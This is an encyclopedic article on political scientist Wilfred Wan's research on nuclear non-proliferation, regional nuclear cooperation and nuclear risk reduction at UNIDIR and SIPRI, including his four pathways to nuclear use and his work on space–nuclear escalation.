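# Wilfred Wan's career and work on nuclear risk at UNIDIR and SIPRI

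## Training and early research on why nuclear weapons spread

Wilfred Wan is a political scientist who studies how nuclear weapons might come to be used and how states can make that less likely. Since 2022 he has directed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Sweden founded SIPRI as an independent institute in 1966, and its yearbook estimates the size of every nuclear arsenal. SIPRI's staff profile, *Dr Wilfred Wan*, lists his recent subjects as nuclear risk reduction, the verification of disarmament, and related questions of arms control. He came to SIPRI from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, an autonomous institute within the UN that does research for diplomats who negotiate over weapons. His earliest work was on why nuclear weapons spread to some states and not to others, and what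 international institutions can do about it.

Most of that early work concerns the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognizes five nuclear weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, describes the treaty as a bargain that its American and Soviet drafters thought they needed to get other states to join. Under Articles I to III, the nuclear weapon states undertake not to pass on their weapons, and the others undertake not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and Article VI commits the parties to work toward disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970. By 1995, when the parties agreed to extend it indefinitely, 178 states had joined, and the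 number is now 190. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Those four also have nuclear weapons, so there are nine nuclear-armed states.

Non-proliferation means keeping nuclear weapons from reaching more states or armed groups. Arms control limits the weapons of states that intend to keep them. The 2010 New START treaty, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Disarmament gets rid of the weapons, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Nuclear risk reduction covers measures that make any use of nuclear weapons less likely while the weapons still exist, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. These aims can conflict. A hotline removes no warheads, and some states without nuclear weapons suspect that the nuclear-armed states offer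 risk reduction in place of the disarmament promised in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Arguments about nuclear risk often center on strategic stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early and to build more. Stability also depends heavily on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Leaders are more tempted to act early if a radar gives a false alarm or if they doubt that an order will get through.

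### From Irvine to Tokyo

Wan earned his PhD in political science at the University of California, Irvine. According to *Wilfred Wan*, a European Leadership Network profile from his UNIDIR years, he was also a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. There he worked with the international security program and the Project on Managing the Atom, which studies nuclear weapons and nuclear energy together. He then held two posts in Tokyo, one at Hitotsubashi University and the other a postdoctoral fellowship at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, awarded jointly by that university and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder. His publications from this period mainly cover the non-proliferation regime (the NPT and the inspections, export controls and less formal arrangements around it),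 sanctions, and regional cooperation.

### The regime as a firewall

Political scientists have usually explained the spread of nuclear weapons one country at a time. In these accounts, a government wants the bomb because a rival has it, because it brings prestige, or because scientists and officers at home lobby for it. Research on diffusion instead examines how one country's actions can change what others are able or inclined to do. Etel Solingen, a professor of political science at Irvine, made diffusion the theme of the International Studies Association's 2013 convention. Wan wrote an article for the special journal issue that grew out of the convention.

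*The Politics of International Diffusion* (Solingen and Börzel, 2014) introduced that issue and gave its contributors a shared scheme. In this scheme, diffusion starts with a stimulus, an event or model that others might copy. News of it travels through a medium, the political surroundings, which can speed it up or slow it down. Political agents then help it along or block it, depending on how it affects them, and the outcome ranges from no spread to full spread.

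Wan found several such stimuli in the nuclear case. The arsenals of the five nuclear weapon states arguably gave others a reason to want their own, while states that chose to abstain set the opposite example. The NPT was a blueprint for spreading norms and procedures against nuclear weapons. Violations by NPT members gave other governments a model for cheating and a strong reason to tighten the rules. Most of the article is about the treaty and the violations.

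Wan compares the nonproliferation regime to a firewall and ties its turning points to particular shocks, which either revealed that nuclear technology was already spreading or raised fears of a new or faster spread. A shock of the first kind came after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a secret weapons program in Iraq, a member of the NPT. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, adopted a protocol giving its inspectors wider access. India's 1974 test was more of a warning about the future. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and to whom.

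As Solingen and Börzel summarize it, Wan's argument is that the regime needed shocks in order to change because its architects had trouble judging how easily nuclear weapons could spread under the conditions of the day. Their misjudgments led to the moments when the regime had to transform itself. India's 1974 test came in a different international setting from the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 or the North Korean tests of 2006, 2009 and 2013, so the danger of further spread and the countermeasures differed each time. Wan also looked beyond the treaty to looser arrangements such as the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which states cooperate to intercept suspect shipments. He considered threats from terrorist organizations and from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology abroad.

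Wan concluded that the regime had been relatively successful, with intermittent crises of adjustment. I would not rely heavily on his claim that it had been relatively successful.

Many states that could have built nuclear weapons had other reasons not to, such as an American security guarantee, so counting nuclear-armed states cannot isolate the effect of the treaty. The argument about shocks is stronger because it explains the timing of reforms that otherwise look haphazard, but it is weaker on shocks that led to no reform. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the weapons program. They were clear evidence of the program, yet no overhaul of the regime followed. Israel had never joined the NPT, but neither had India in 1974. The difference probably lies in what the major powers wanted to do about each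 country, which a theory of shocks does not explain.

### Joint work with Etel Solingen

Solingen's list of publications includes five pieces with Wan from 2015 to 2017. Two of them, "Why do States Pursue Nuclear Weapons (or Not)" (2015) and "International Security: Nuclear (Non-) Proliferation" (2017), are reference articles on the causes of proliferation. Both titles include, in brackets, the cases where nuclear weapons do not spread. These cases matter because a theory that explains only the nine nuclear-armed states leaves out most of the evidence. Japan, Germany and Brazil, for example, have the industry to build nuclear weapons but have not done so.

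Solingen had already offered a well-known answer in her 2007 book *Nuclear Logics*. Leaders who stay in power by opening their economies to trade and investment have good reason to avoid a weapons program, because it scares off investors and invites sanctions. Leaders who depend on protected industries and the military have less to lose. On this view, how leaders stay in power explains much of the contrast between East Asia, where most governments gave up their nuclear ambitions, and the Middle East, where several pursued them.

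The most theoretical of the joint pieces, *Critical junctures, developmental pathways, and incremental change in security institutions* (Solingen and Wan, 2016), discusses historical institutionalism, a tradition that explains institutions by the order of events in their history. At a critical juncture, several futures are open and a choice among them has lasting effects. Afterward, reversing that choice becomes harder, and change mostly comes in small steps. Scholars of international security had largely made little use of this tradition. Solingen and Wan reviewed why these scholars had resisted it, then used its tools to examine, among other things, why regions had followed such different paths in security. They published an expanded version in 2017.

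The chapter resembles Wan's firewall article, in which shocks play much the same role as critical junctures, but its attention to small steps is a useful correction. The NPT reached 178 parties by 1995 through a long series of separate national decisions that no single crisis explains.

Wan and Solingen wrote a paper on sanctions, "Countering Nuclear Proliferation", for a United Nations University project assessing a quarter-century of UN sanctions. The project met in New York State in February 2016, when the record of sanctions looked mixed. North Korea had carried out its fourth nuclear test that January, after almost ten years of Security Council sanctions. Ten days after the test, most UN sanctions on Iran ended because Iran had carried out the first steps of its 2015 nuclear agreement.

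The contrast may reflect who gains and loses from sanctions and rewards within the target country, which Solingen examined in a 2012 volume on sanctions and proliferation. Sanctions that hurt politically influential exporters may strengthen demands for a deal. In a closed economy, the same measures hurt fewer influential people and can even enrich officials who control smuggling. This explanation would fit Iran and North Korea reasonably well, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

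### *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation*

The University of Georgia Press published Wan's book, *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation*, in June 2018. It starts from the view that disarmament had stalled, plans to modernize nuclear forces were widespread, and new routes to proliferation were emerging. Wan argues for moving much non-proliferation work to the regional level, where arrangements could be more specialized and closer to local problems. In his account, stronger regional orders would help keep the global order viable rather than replace it.

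There are good reasons to start with regions. A nuclear program usually worries neighboring states most, and it is hard to give one region's dispute enough time at a global conference. The 2015 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document largely because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Regional arrangements also have a track record. Nuclear-weapon-free zones, in which the states of a region ban nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty, already cover Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia.

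In *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Wan draws on theories of regionalism, security governance and international institutions to identify conditions that favor nuclear cooperation. The region needs some shared institutions. The political, economic and military relations among its states also matter, as does their awareness of being a region. Most distinctively, Wan argues that the institutions need not have anything to do with nuclear weapons. Governments that already work together on trade or pollution have officials who know each other, procedures for handling disputes, and some experience of whether the others keep their word.

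Wan uses Latin America as the model. He describes how regional organizations, dialogues and ad hoc arrangements gradually took on more economic, environmental and human security questions (human security means the safety of people rather than states), and how this provided a foundation for nuclear cooperation. The dates only partly fit this argument. Latin American states opened their nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty for signature in 1967, long before much of the region's present institutional network existed. But Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear programs, stayed outside its full obligations until 1994, three years after they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear materials and helped found Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The case is therefore better evidence that regional ties can strengthen a weak nuclear arrangement than that they must come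 first.

Wan then applies the framework to Northeast Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. For each region, he asks how large the proliferation threat is and what kind it is, how likely the region is to deal with it given its existing institutions, and what form a stronger nuclear order would probably take. He compares the regions to see whether the conditions that helped in Latin America exist elsewhere. The comparison alone cannot show that these conditions would lead to cooperation, because two of the three regions do not yet have a robust nuclear order.

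Regional cooperation looks easiest where the danger is smallest, which is a problem for the proposal. Southeast Asia has a long-standing regional organization, ASEAN, and a 1995 treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and none of its states has nuclear weapons. Northeast Asia has dense trade but much less developed security institutions, and cooperation there has to account for a nuclear-armed North Korea as well as China, Russia and the American alliances with Japan and South Korea. In the Middle East, Israel has nuclear weapons, and several of its neighbors have at various times refused to recognize it as a state. A defender of Wan's approach could reply that this is a reason to build ordinary regional institutions early, before a nuclear crisis makes every meeting a test of strength. The gradual way cooperation developed in Latin America gives that reply some support.

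Regional institutions may not explain Latin America's nuclear restraint. Solingen had used the same history in a 2001 article on lessons for the Middle East, and the domestic account in *Nuclear Logics* suggests a different reading of it. If Argentine and Brazilian leaders wanted open economies, they had reason both to found a trade bloc and to give up their nuclear rivalry, so the bloc need not have caused the restraint. Wan's explanation implies that outsiders who want a safer Middle East should help to build regional bodies, even modest ones on water or health. On the domestic account, such bodies will have little effect until their member governments have something to gain from openness.

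## Work at UNIDIR on how nuclear weapons might be used

By April 2017 Wan was a research consultant for UNIDIR and had moved from studying why states acquire nuclear weapons to studying how someone might come to use one. UNIDIR listed him as a researcher in 2019 and early 2020. By December 2020 he was lead researcher in its Weapons of Mass Destruction and Other Strategic Weapons Programme. John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat, led that programme in 2019 and 2020 and took part in most of Wan's projects on nuclear risk.

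### From consequences to probability

After 2010 a number of governments drew attention to what a nuclear explosion in a city would do, and to the likelihood that no state or relief agency could adequately help the victims. Risk is usually defined as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, and few people had studied the probability of nuclear use as carefully as its consequences. *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (Borrie, Caughley and Wan, 2017) addressed that probability. Tim Caughley, a former New Zealand ambassador for disarmament, wrote the opening chapter with Wan.

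Caughley and Wan argue that the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is weak evidence that the danger is small. A few decades are a short record for a rare event, and the nuclear-armed states keep secret much of what they know about accidents and near misses. The volume also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways operators do not foresee, and they spread before anyone can step in. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who also worked at UNIDIR, applied the theory to command and control. Backup systems help only up to a point, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact unexpectedly.

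The same thin record makes it hard to show that the danger is large. Reza Lahidji, an economist who studies nuclear safety, notes in the volume that an American military committee set a numerical limit for acceptable warhead risk in 1968. That limit covers accidents with a weapon, and nobody has a comparable figure for a leader's decision in a crisis. Borrie and colleagues accept that the risk is hard to measure precisely, but they still conclude that investment in new weapons and systems has made a detonation more likely, which is a firmer claim than their evidence supports.

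They advised giving leaders more time to decide, exchanging more information about weapons, and letting independent bodies examine safety inside each nuclear program. They doubted that one set of measures would suit every region. Pakistan, for example, relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces, so it is unlikely to lower its nuclear readiness without security assurances from India.

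Four of Wan's publications from 2019 and 2020 share the main title *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (2019) collected existing proposals for diplomats preparing the next NPT review conference. Wan sorted the proposals under doctrine, strategy, operations and transparency, but found that these categories overlapped. For example, a switch that delays a missile launch is an operational measure, but a government will install one only if its strategy allows for the delay. Wan suggested starting instead from the ways a nuclear war might begin, as the American political scientist Joseph Nye had recommended in 1984.

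### The four pathways

In June 2019, Wan published *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*. Analysts usually divide nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent, with accidents, mistakes and unauthorized launches in the inadvertent group. Wan rejects this division because a leader who orders a strike in response to a false alarm acts both on purpose and by mistake. Adding a third category for everything else does not solve this problem. In 2018, Sico van der Meer of Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, had proposed three different categories: unauthorized use, unintended use, and intended use based on incorrect assumptions. His categories cover the false alarm but not a leader who understands the situation correctly and uses nuclear weapons anyway. Wan replaced both schemes with four pathways to use.

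Doctrinal use is the use of nuclear weapons in line with a state's declared policy, including the vague parts of that policy. Most nuclear-armed states say their weapons are mainly for retaliation, though often not only against a nuclear attack. In 2018 the United States said its weapons also deterred "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which some readers took to include cyberattacks. Russia's 2014 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. A leader has to judge at the time whether an attack is that grave, and one who misreads the other side can start a nuclear war while following stated policy.

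Escalatory use grows out of a conflict or crisis already under way. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. One captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know he had, and by some accounts he held back only after consulting his officers. A more recent cause is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or support systems, so that an attack on one can affect the other. Satellites, for example, often support both kinds of forces. A country that disables a satellite to weaken its opponent's conventional forces may also damage the opponent's nuclear warning system, and the opponent may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

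Unauthorized use is use that the state has not approved, whether by its own officers or by an armed group. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow cut Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev off from the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase, and civilian control of the arsenal lapsed for about three days. Wan also discusses terrorism, for which there is much stronger evidence of intent than of ability. Islamic State obtained about 40 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Iraq, but that material would need much more processing before it could be used in a nuclear bomb.

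Accidental use results from technical or human error. In 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system of the North American air defense command. The warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who learned it was false before he had called the president.

For each pathway Wan sets objectives and gives examples of measures that might serve them.

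| Pathway | Objectives | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Stigmatize nuclear use, narrow the conditions for it, clarify doctrine | No-first-use pledges; ruling out a nuclear response to cyberattack; talks on doctrine |
| Escalatory | Make behavior more predictable, strengthen restraint, prevent crises | Information exchange on weapons; lower alert levels; limits on provocative exercises |
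| Unauthorized | Protect weapons and materials, assess the risks to them better | Independent oversight; shared intelligence on thefts and security breaches |
| Accidental | Strengthen safety features, give operators more control, contain errors | Coded locks on weapons; two types of warning sensor; joint monitoring of launches |

The pathways overlap. If the Soviet captain needed an order from Moscow to fire, which is disputed, his launch would have been unauthorized as well as escalatory. Wan thinks crises probably do most to connect the pathways. In a crisis, leaders make wider threats, as President John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere. Forces also go on alert, which ties warning and response systems more closely together and exposes unanticipated faults.

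### A false alarm in a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbors have exchanged air strikes over a border, and one has put its missiles on high alert. A faulty computer then reports an incoming attack, a technical error that belongs to the accidental pathway. In peacetime the officers on duty would probably doubt the report, but after a week of fighting they half expect an attack and find it believable. The country's policy is to retaliate, and the president believes she has only minutes to fire before incoming missiles destroy her own. She orders a launch that is deliberate, authorized and in line with policy, even though there was no attack.

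Wan classes a launch driven by a false alarm as accidental, even though someone deliberately orders it, so his scheme keeps the ambiguity he found in the older division. He acknowledges that the categories are not "hard and fast". They are useful in practice because each link in the chain of events suggests a way to break it. A ground radar could contradict the faulty report. A hotline would let the president ask her opponent what was happening. If missiles were kept at a lower state of readiness, she might have hours to decide, and a doctrine that ruled out firing on warning alone would remove the pressure to act before anyone knew whether the warning was real.

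The framework is less useful for choosing among these remedies because it assigns no probabilities. A government that can adopt only one measure cannot use it to tell where the risk is greatest. Some measures also reduce one risk but increase another. For example, letting field commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital protects a country against an attack on its leaders but makes unauthorized use easier. Wan lists proposals but leaves the analysis of their individual advantages and drawbacks to studies of particular regions.

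### Objections

States disagree about which measures reduce nuclear risk. Supporters of lower alert levels want to prevent a hasty launch in a crisis. Opponents answer that forces that need hours to prepare are a tempting target, so lower alert levels could weaken deterrence and invite a first strike. They also worry that the change would make each side's posture harder to predict. Wan traces the disagreement to different priorities and strategic cultures. He argues that governments should examine each measure in the setting where they would apply it, and that explaining their fears to each other in itself lowers the chance of a misreading. This is sensible, but the framework paper expressly sets aside the hardest question, which is whether lower alert levels damage deterrence.

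Many states without nuclear weapons worry instead that risk reduction will replace disarmament. They have some grounds for this, since nuclear-armed states often cite safety and reliability to justify new weapons programs. Wan answers that modernization may prevent accidents while making weapons more usable in war, so a state cannot present it as risk reduction without considering the other pathways to nuclear use. He regards risk reduction as worthwhile in itself and as a way to make disarmament talks easier. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a paper on NATO, Wan (2020) adds that it is no substitute for disarmament and that eliminating the weapons would be the ultimate risk reduction step. But his position gives non-nuclear states no way to hold others to it, because a government can set up a hotline, take credit for it and keep every warhead.

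Skeptics such as the French strategist Bruno Tertrais doubt that the risk of nuclear use is as high as others suppose, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Wan grants that good management rather than luck may explain the record, but argues that management would still have to change as cyber weapons, new missiles and more automation alter the systems involved. This argument is stronger than an appeal to past near misses because it holds even if Tertrais is right about the past.

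### Regions and NATO

*Closing Pathways to Use* (UNIDIR, 2020), which Wan edited, contains the regional studies that the framework called for. Borrie wrote about technology, and the analyst Ankit Panda wrote about great-power rivalry. Four other specialists covered Europe, Northeast Asia, Southern Asia and the Middle East. Podvig and James Revill, another UNIDIR colleague, joined the contributors at a two-day workshop in November 2019.

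A proposal by Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, gave some support to Wan's view that context can settle arguments about alert levels. India, Pakistan and China already kept their weapons at low readiness, so she proposed that they formalize the practice. Washington or Moscow might see such a measure as a dangerous concession, but it would not change what these three governments were doing. Wan acknowledged that proposals for multilateral commitments to lower alert levels or no first use had stalled.

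Contributors to the volume raised some doubts about the regional approach, which Wan had favored since *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation*. India plans against China as well as Pakistan, and China watches the United States, so Sethi preferred steps by one or two governments to a regional scheme. Hassan Elbahtimy of King's College London found that Israel's refusal to discuss its arsenal made direct talks on nuclear risk in the Middle East impractical, and he recommended general confidence-building instead. Wan concluded that regional work had to be accompanied by action at other levels, and noted that the contributors placed most of the burden on the nuclear-armed states.

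The volume called for more dialogue, restraint, better crisis communication and a high-level commitment to reduce nuclear risk. Two of the more modest hopes it expressed were soon met. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, and in January 2022 the five recognized nuclear weapon states repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Agreement on that principle evidently did little to restrain nuclear threats, as Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and President Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness within days.

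Wan's NATO paper, which the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome published in December 2020, runs the alliance's history through the four pathways:

- **Doctrinal:** In 1990 NATO called its nuclear forces "weapons of last resort", and in 2010 it dropped earlier language about their essential role.
- **Escalatory:** After the Cold War it eliminated its ground-launched nuclear weapons and removed others from surface ships. In 1996 it said it had no plan to deploy nuclear weapons on the territory of new members.
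- **Unauthorized:** It held exercises and workshops on nuclear terrorism, some of them with Russia.
- **Accidental:** It agreed with Russia in 1997 to consult on nuclear safety.

Wan presents this record as a source of lessons for other states. But most of the steps date from years when relations with Moscow were improving or at least workable. They may show that risk reduction is easier between friendlier governments, which is less encouraging for governments that need it because they are hostile to each other.

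### Cyber threats and verification

*Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* already included a chapter on cyber threats, by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of the London institute Chatham House. In his framework, Wan explains why such threats affect more than one pathway. An intruder without access to any weapon could feed false data into a warning system and lead a government to launch under its own doctrine. Even a false news story can have some effect, as in 2016, when one prompted Pakistan's defense minister to threaten Israel with nuclear weapons online. Wan found no outward sign, however, that it influenced either state's decisions. He returned to the subject in 2021 in *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a UNIDIR paper written with Andraz Kastelic and Eleanor Krabill.

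States are often urged to declare each other's nuclear command systems off-limits to hacking. Wan judged in the 2020 volume that such a pledge would probably be more symbolic than verifiable. He also worked on the verification of disarmament at UNIDIR. Inspectors can count missiles and launchers, as they did under New START. Confirming that a state has dismantled a particular warhead is harder, because the state wants to keep the design secret. Inspectors have nothing to examine when a state promises how its leader will act in a future crisis.

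### Into diplomacy

In the press release for UNIDIR's framework, *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), Borrie said the challenge was to turn governments' support for risk reduction into concrete action. Wan worked directly on one such effort, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), a dialogue among nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states that the United States began in 2019. India, Israel and Pakistan take part, although they are outside the NPT. Ambassadors Michael Biontino and Jarmo Viinanen chaired its subgroup on risk reduction, and Wan assisted them as a facilitator from outside government.

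In *Interim Measures to Reduce the Risks Associated with Nuclear Weapons*, Biontino and Viinanen summarize the discussion that followed the NPT review conference of August 2022, the year Wan moved to SIPRI. They describe risk reduction as neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for disarmament. This addresses non-nuclear states' worry that risk reduction could replace disarmament, and it denies nuclear-armed states an excuse for delay. They also note that no one can verify doctrinal restraint in advance. The paper reports differing views rather than a consensus.

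Its list of ways nuclear weapons might be used closely resembles Wan's. The definition of intentional use, "in accordance with declaratory policies and ambiguities thereof", matches his definition of doctrinal use word for word. The accidental and unauthorized categories are nearly the same. But the list replaces his category of escalatory use with "use by miscalculation", which covers mistaken assumptions and crises that spiral out of control.

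The new wording brought back the word "intentional" and left a gap that the 2019 framework had filled. Wan's escalatory pathway also included calculated use, such as a battlefield strike by a government that is losing a conventional war. If that government has not declared such a policy, the strike fits neither the intentional category nor miscalculation. In the UNIDIR volume, Wan had already observed that the five recognized nuclear weapon states preferred to talk about misunderstandings rather than deliberate use in limited conflicts. It is easier for rivals to agree that they might misread each other than to discuss when they would use nuclear weapons on purpose.

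Clingendael, where van der Meer had devised the categories that Wan criticized, later used Wan's four pathways. UNIDIR thanked Wan in a compendium it published in 2026, four years after he moved to Stockholm.

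## Directing SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme from 2022

Wan became director of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme in 2022 and was speaking publicly for it by that June. The programme covers more subjects than his work in Geneva did. SIPRI's *Weapons of mass destruction* page lists research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missile proliferation and space security, as well as the monitoring of nuclear forces. SIPRI is one of six institutes that manage the European Union's network of research centers on non-proliferation.

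As director, Wan writes studies with members of his staff, comments on nuclear developments and works with outside institutions. He contributed to the *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* report and co-leads a working group on policy and international law at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. Programme staff attended the 2026 NPT review conference. In June 2026, SIPRI hosted workshops on European space security and on how different countries teach nuclear disarmament (SIPRI 2026).

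People other than Wan write much of the programme's work. SIPRI lists a 2025 report by his colleague Tytti Erästö on confidence-building in Korea and another, by three other authors, on export controls for nuclear technology. Governments pay for some of the research. The Dutch foreign ministry funded Wan's 2024 study of space, and the Australian defense department his study of submarines the same year.

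### The Yearbook and the warhead count

Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, compiles the Yearbook's warhead estimates with Matt Korda and other colleagues. Kristensen and Korda are associates of Wan's programme. Wan's public role has been to interpret the figures. His comments are judgments about where nuclear policy is going, and the warhead counts alone are not enough to confirm them.

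SIPRI launched its 2022 Yearbook in June, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It put the number of nuclear warheads worldwide at 12,705. "All of the nuclear-armed states are increasing or upgrading their arsenals," Wan said in a statement reported by the Taipei Times, adding that most were also sharpening their nuclear rhetoric. According to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2022* (2023), the release drew about 4,500 media mentions, up from 1,900 the year before. The war probably explains most of that increase.

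SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the total at 12,187 in January 2026. The fall of 518 is misleading because Russia and the United States were still dismantling warheads they had retired years earlier. Military stockpiles, which hold the warheads available for use, grew from about 9,440 to 9,745 over the same four years. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reported that China had 620 warheads, 20 more than a year earlier. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal.

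The 2026 press release quoted Kristensen, Korda and SIPRI's new director, Karim Haggag. In an essay for the Alva Myrdal Centre that month, Wan wrote that reductions had stagnated over the previous decade and that all the nuclear weapon states were modernizing, with some adding warheads and disclosing less about them. This was more precise than his 2022 comment, in which "increasing or upgrading" covered both building more warheads and replacing an old missile. SIPRI had warned in 2022 that the long decline in the world total of warheads could soon reverse. That had not yet happened, though the growth in usable warheads suggests it could.

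### Satellites and the nuclear threshold

*Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024) examines how a clash involving satellites could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Nivedita Raju researches space security in Wan's programme. In an earlier paper, Raju and Erästö identified the satellites that matter to nuclear deterrence and the weapons that threaten them.

China, Russia and the United States use satellites to detect missile launches, carry orders, gather intelligence and guide weapons. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and this entanglement, which Wan had described at UNIDIR, is the main source of danger. Leaders who lose a warning satellite to an attack during a conventional war may think a nuclear first strike is starting and decide to use their own nuclear weapons before those are destroyed.

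All three governments understand this danger, but Raju and Wan argue that this may not deter attacks on such satellites because the thresholds for nuclear use are vague. In 2018 the United States named attacks on its warning systems among those that might justify a nuclear response, but in 2022 it referred more loosely to attacks with "strategic effect". Russia's 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical sites, which could include satellites, if the damage would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond. China's no-first-use pledge formally rules out such a response, but China publishes less about its military plans for space, and some Chinese writing discusses pre-emptive action there.

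Events in orbit are also hard to interpret. A satellite may fail because of radiation, debris or a cyberattack, and its owner may not know which. Chinese, Russian and American spacecraft have approached one another without coordination in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where states keep some of their most valuable military satellites. Private companies add to the confusion. After SpaceX supplied its Starlink internet service to Ukraine, Russia warned at the UN that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation.

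Past incidents have involved both mistakes and restraint. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite mistook reflected sunlight for a missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, waited for confirmation that never came. A cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut off Ukrainian forces and civilian users across Europe, but did not lead to nuclear use. No state has physically destroyed another's satellite. Raju and Wan rely mainly on official doctrine and statements, which are better evidence of what governments want their rivals to fear than of what those governments would do.

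Raju and Wan acknowledge that an attack on a satellite need not lead to escalation. They note that when Ukraine struck bases housing some of Russia's strategic forces in 2023, Russia responded only with conventional weapons. They find this only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test because both countries have nuclear weapons. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, but SIPRI found that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The conflict shows that an attack on entangled forces need not lead to nuclear use, though it was too short to establish what would happen if a major power lost its warning satellites.

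Raju and Wan's most direct recommendation is a commitment not to attack or disrupt NC3 systems. In 2020 Wan had judged that a similar pledge against hacking would be more symbolic than verifiable. Raju and Wan concede that full verification would be difficult, but suggest checks at a limited number of sites, modeled on New START, and expect the promise itself to ease tensions. Such checks could confirm what a site contains but not whether someone was preparing to jam NC3 systems. Their proposed rule against approaching another state's satellite without consent looks more practical, because other governments can track a spacecraft that breaks it.

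They also recommend:

- hotlines for incidents in space, and a Chinese counterpart to the centers through which Washington and Moscow exchange arms control notifications;
- a broader ban on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which 155 states supported in a 2022 UN resolution, though China, Russia and India did not;
- an agreed understanding of what private companies may do in a war;
- fuller and faster registration of satellites, including their purpose.

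Raju and Wan suggested that the United States forgo space-based missile defense for five to ten years to ease Chinese and Russian fears about their ability to retaliate. At the time, the United States was pursuing sensors in space but not interceptors. The Trump administration has since planned Golden Dome, a missile defense system that is to include interceptors in orbit and may cost $1.2 trillion. Diplomacy over weapons in space also suffered a setback in April 2024, when Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States had earlier claimed that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

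SIPRI has continued the work without Wan as an author. SIPRI (2025) proposed four parameters for judging how escalatory an act in space might appear, addressing the vagueness that Raju and Wan had criticized. Raju and Grego (2025) focused on Europe in *The Space–Nuclear Nexus in European Security*.

### Submarines in the Indo-Pacific

Erästö, Su and Wan (2024) found a similar danger at sea in *Navigating Security Dilemmas in Indo-Pacific Waters*. A security dilemma arises when one state arms to defend itself and another sees this as preparation to attack and arms in response. Several Southeast Asian governments, for example, have bought submarines as a fairly cheap way to keep a stronger navy out of their waters. But submarines can also blockade ports or fire missiles at targets on land, so neighbors have reason to worry.

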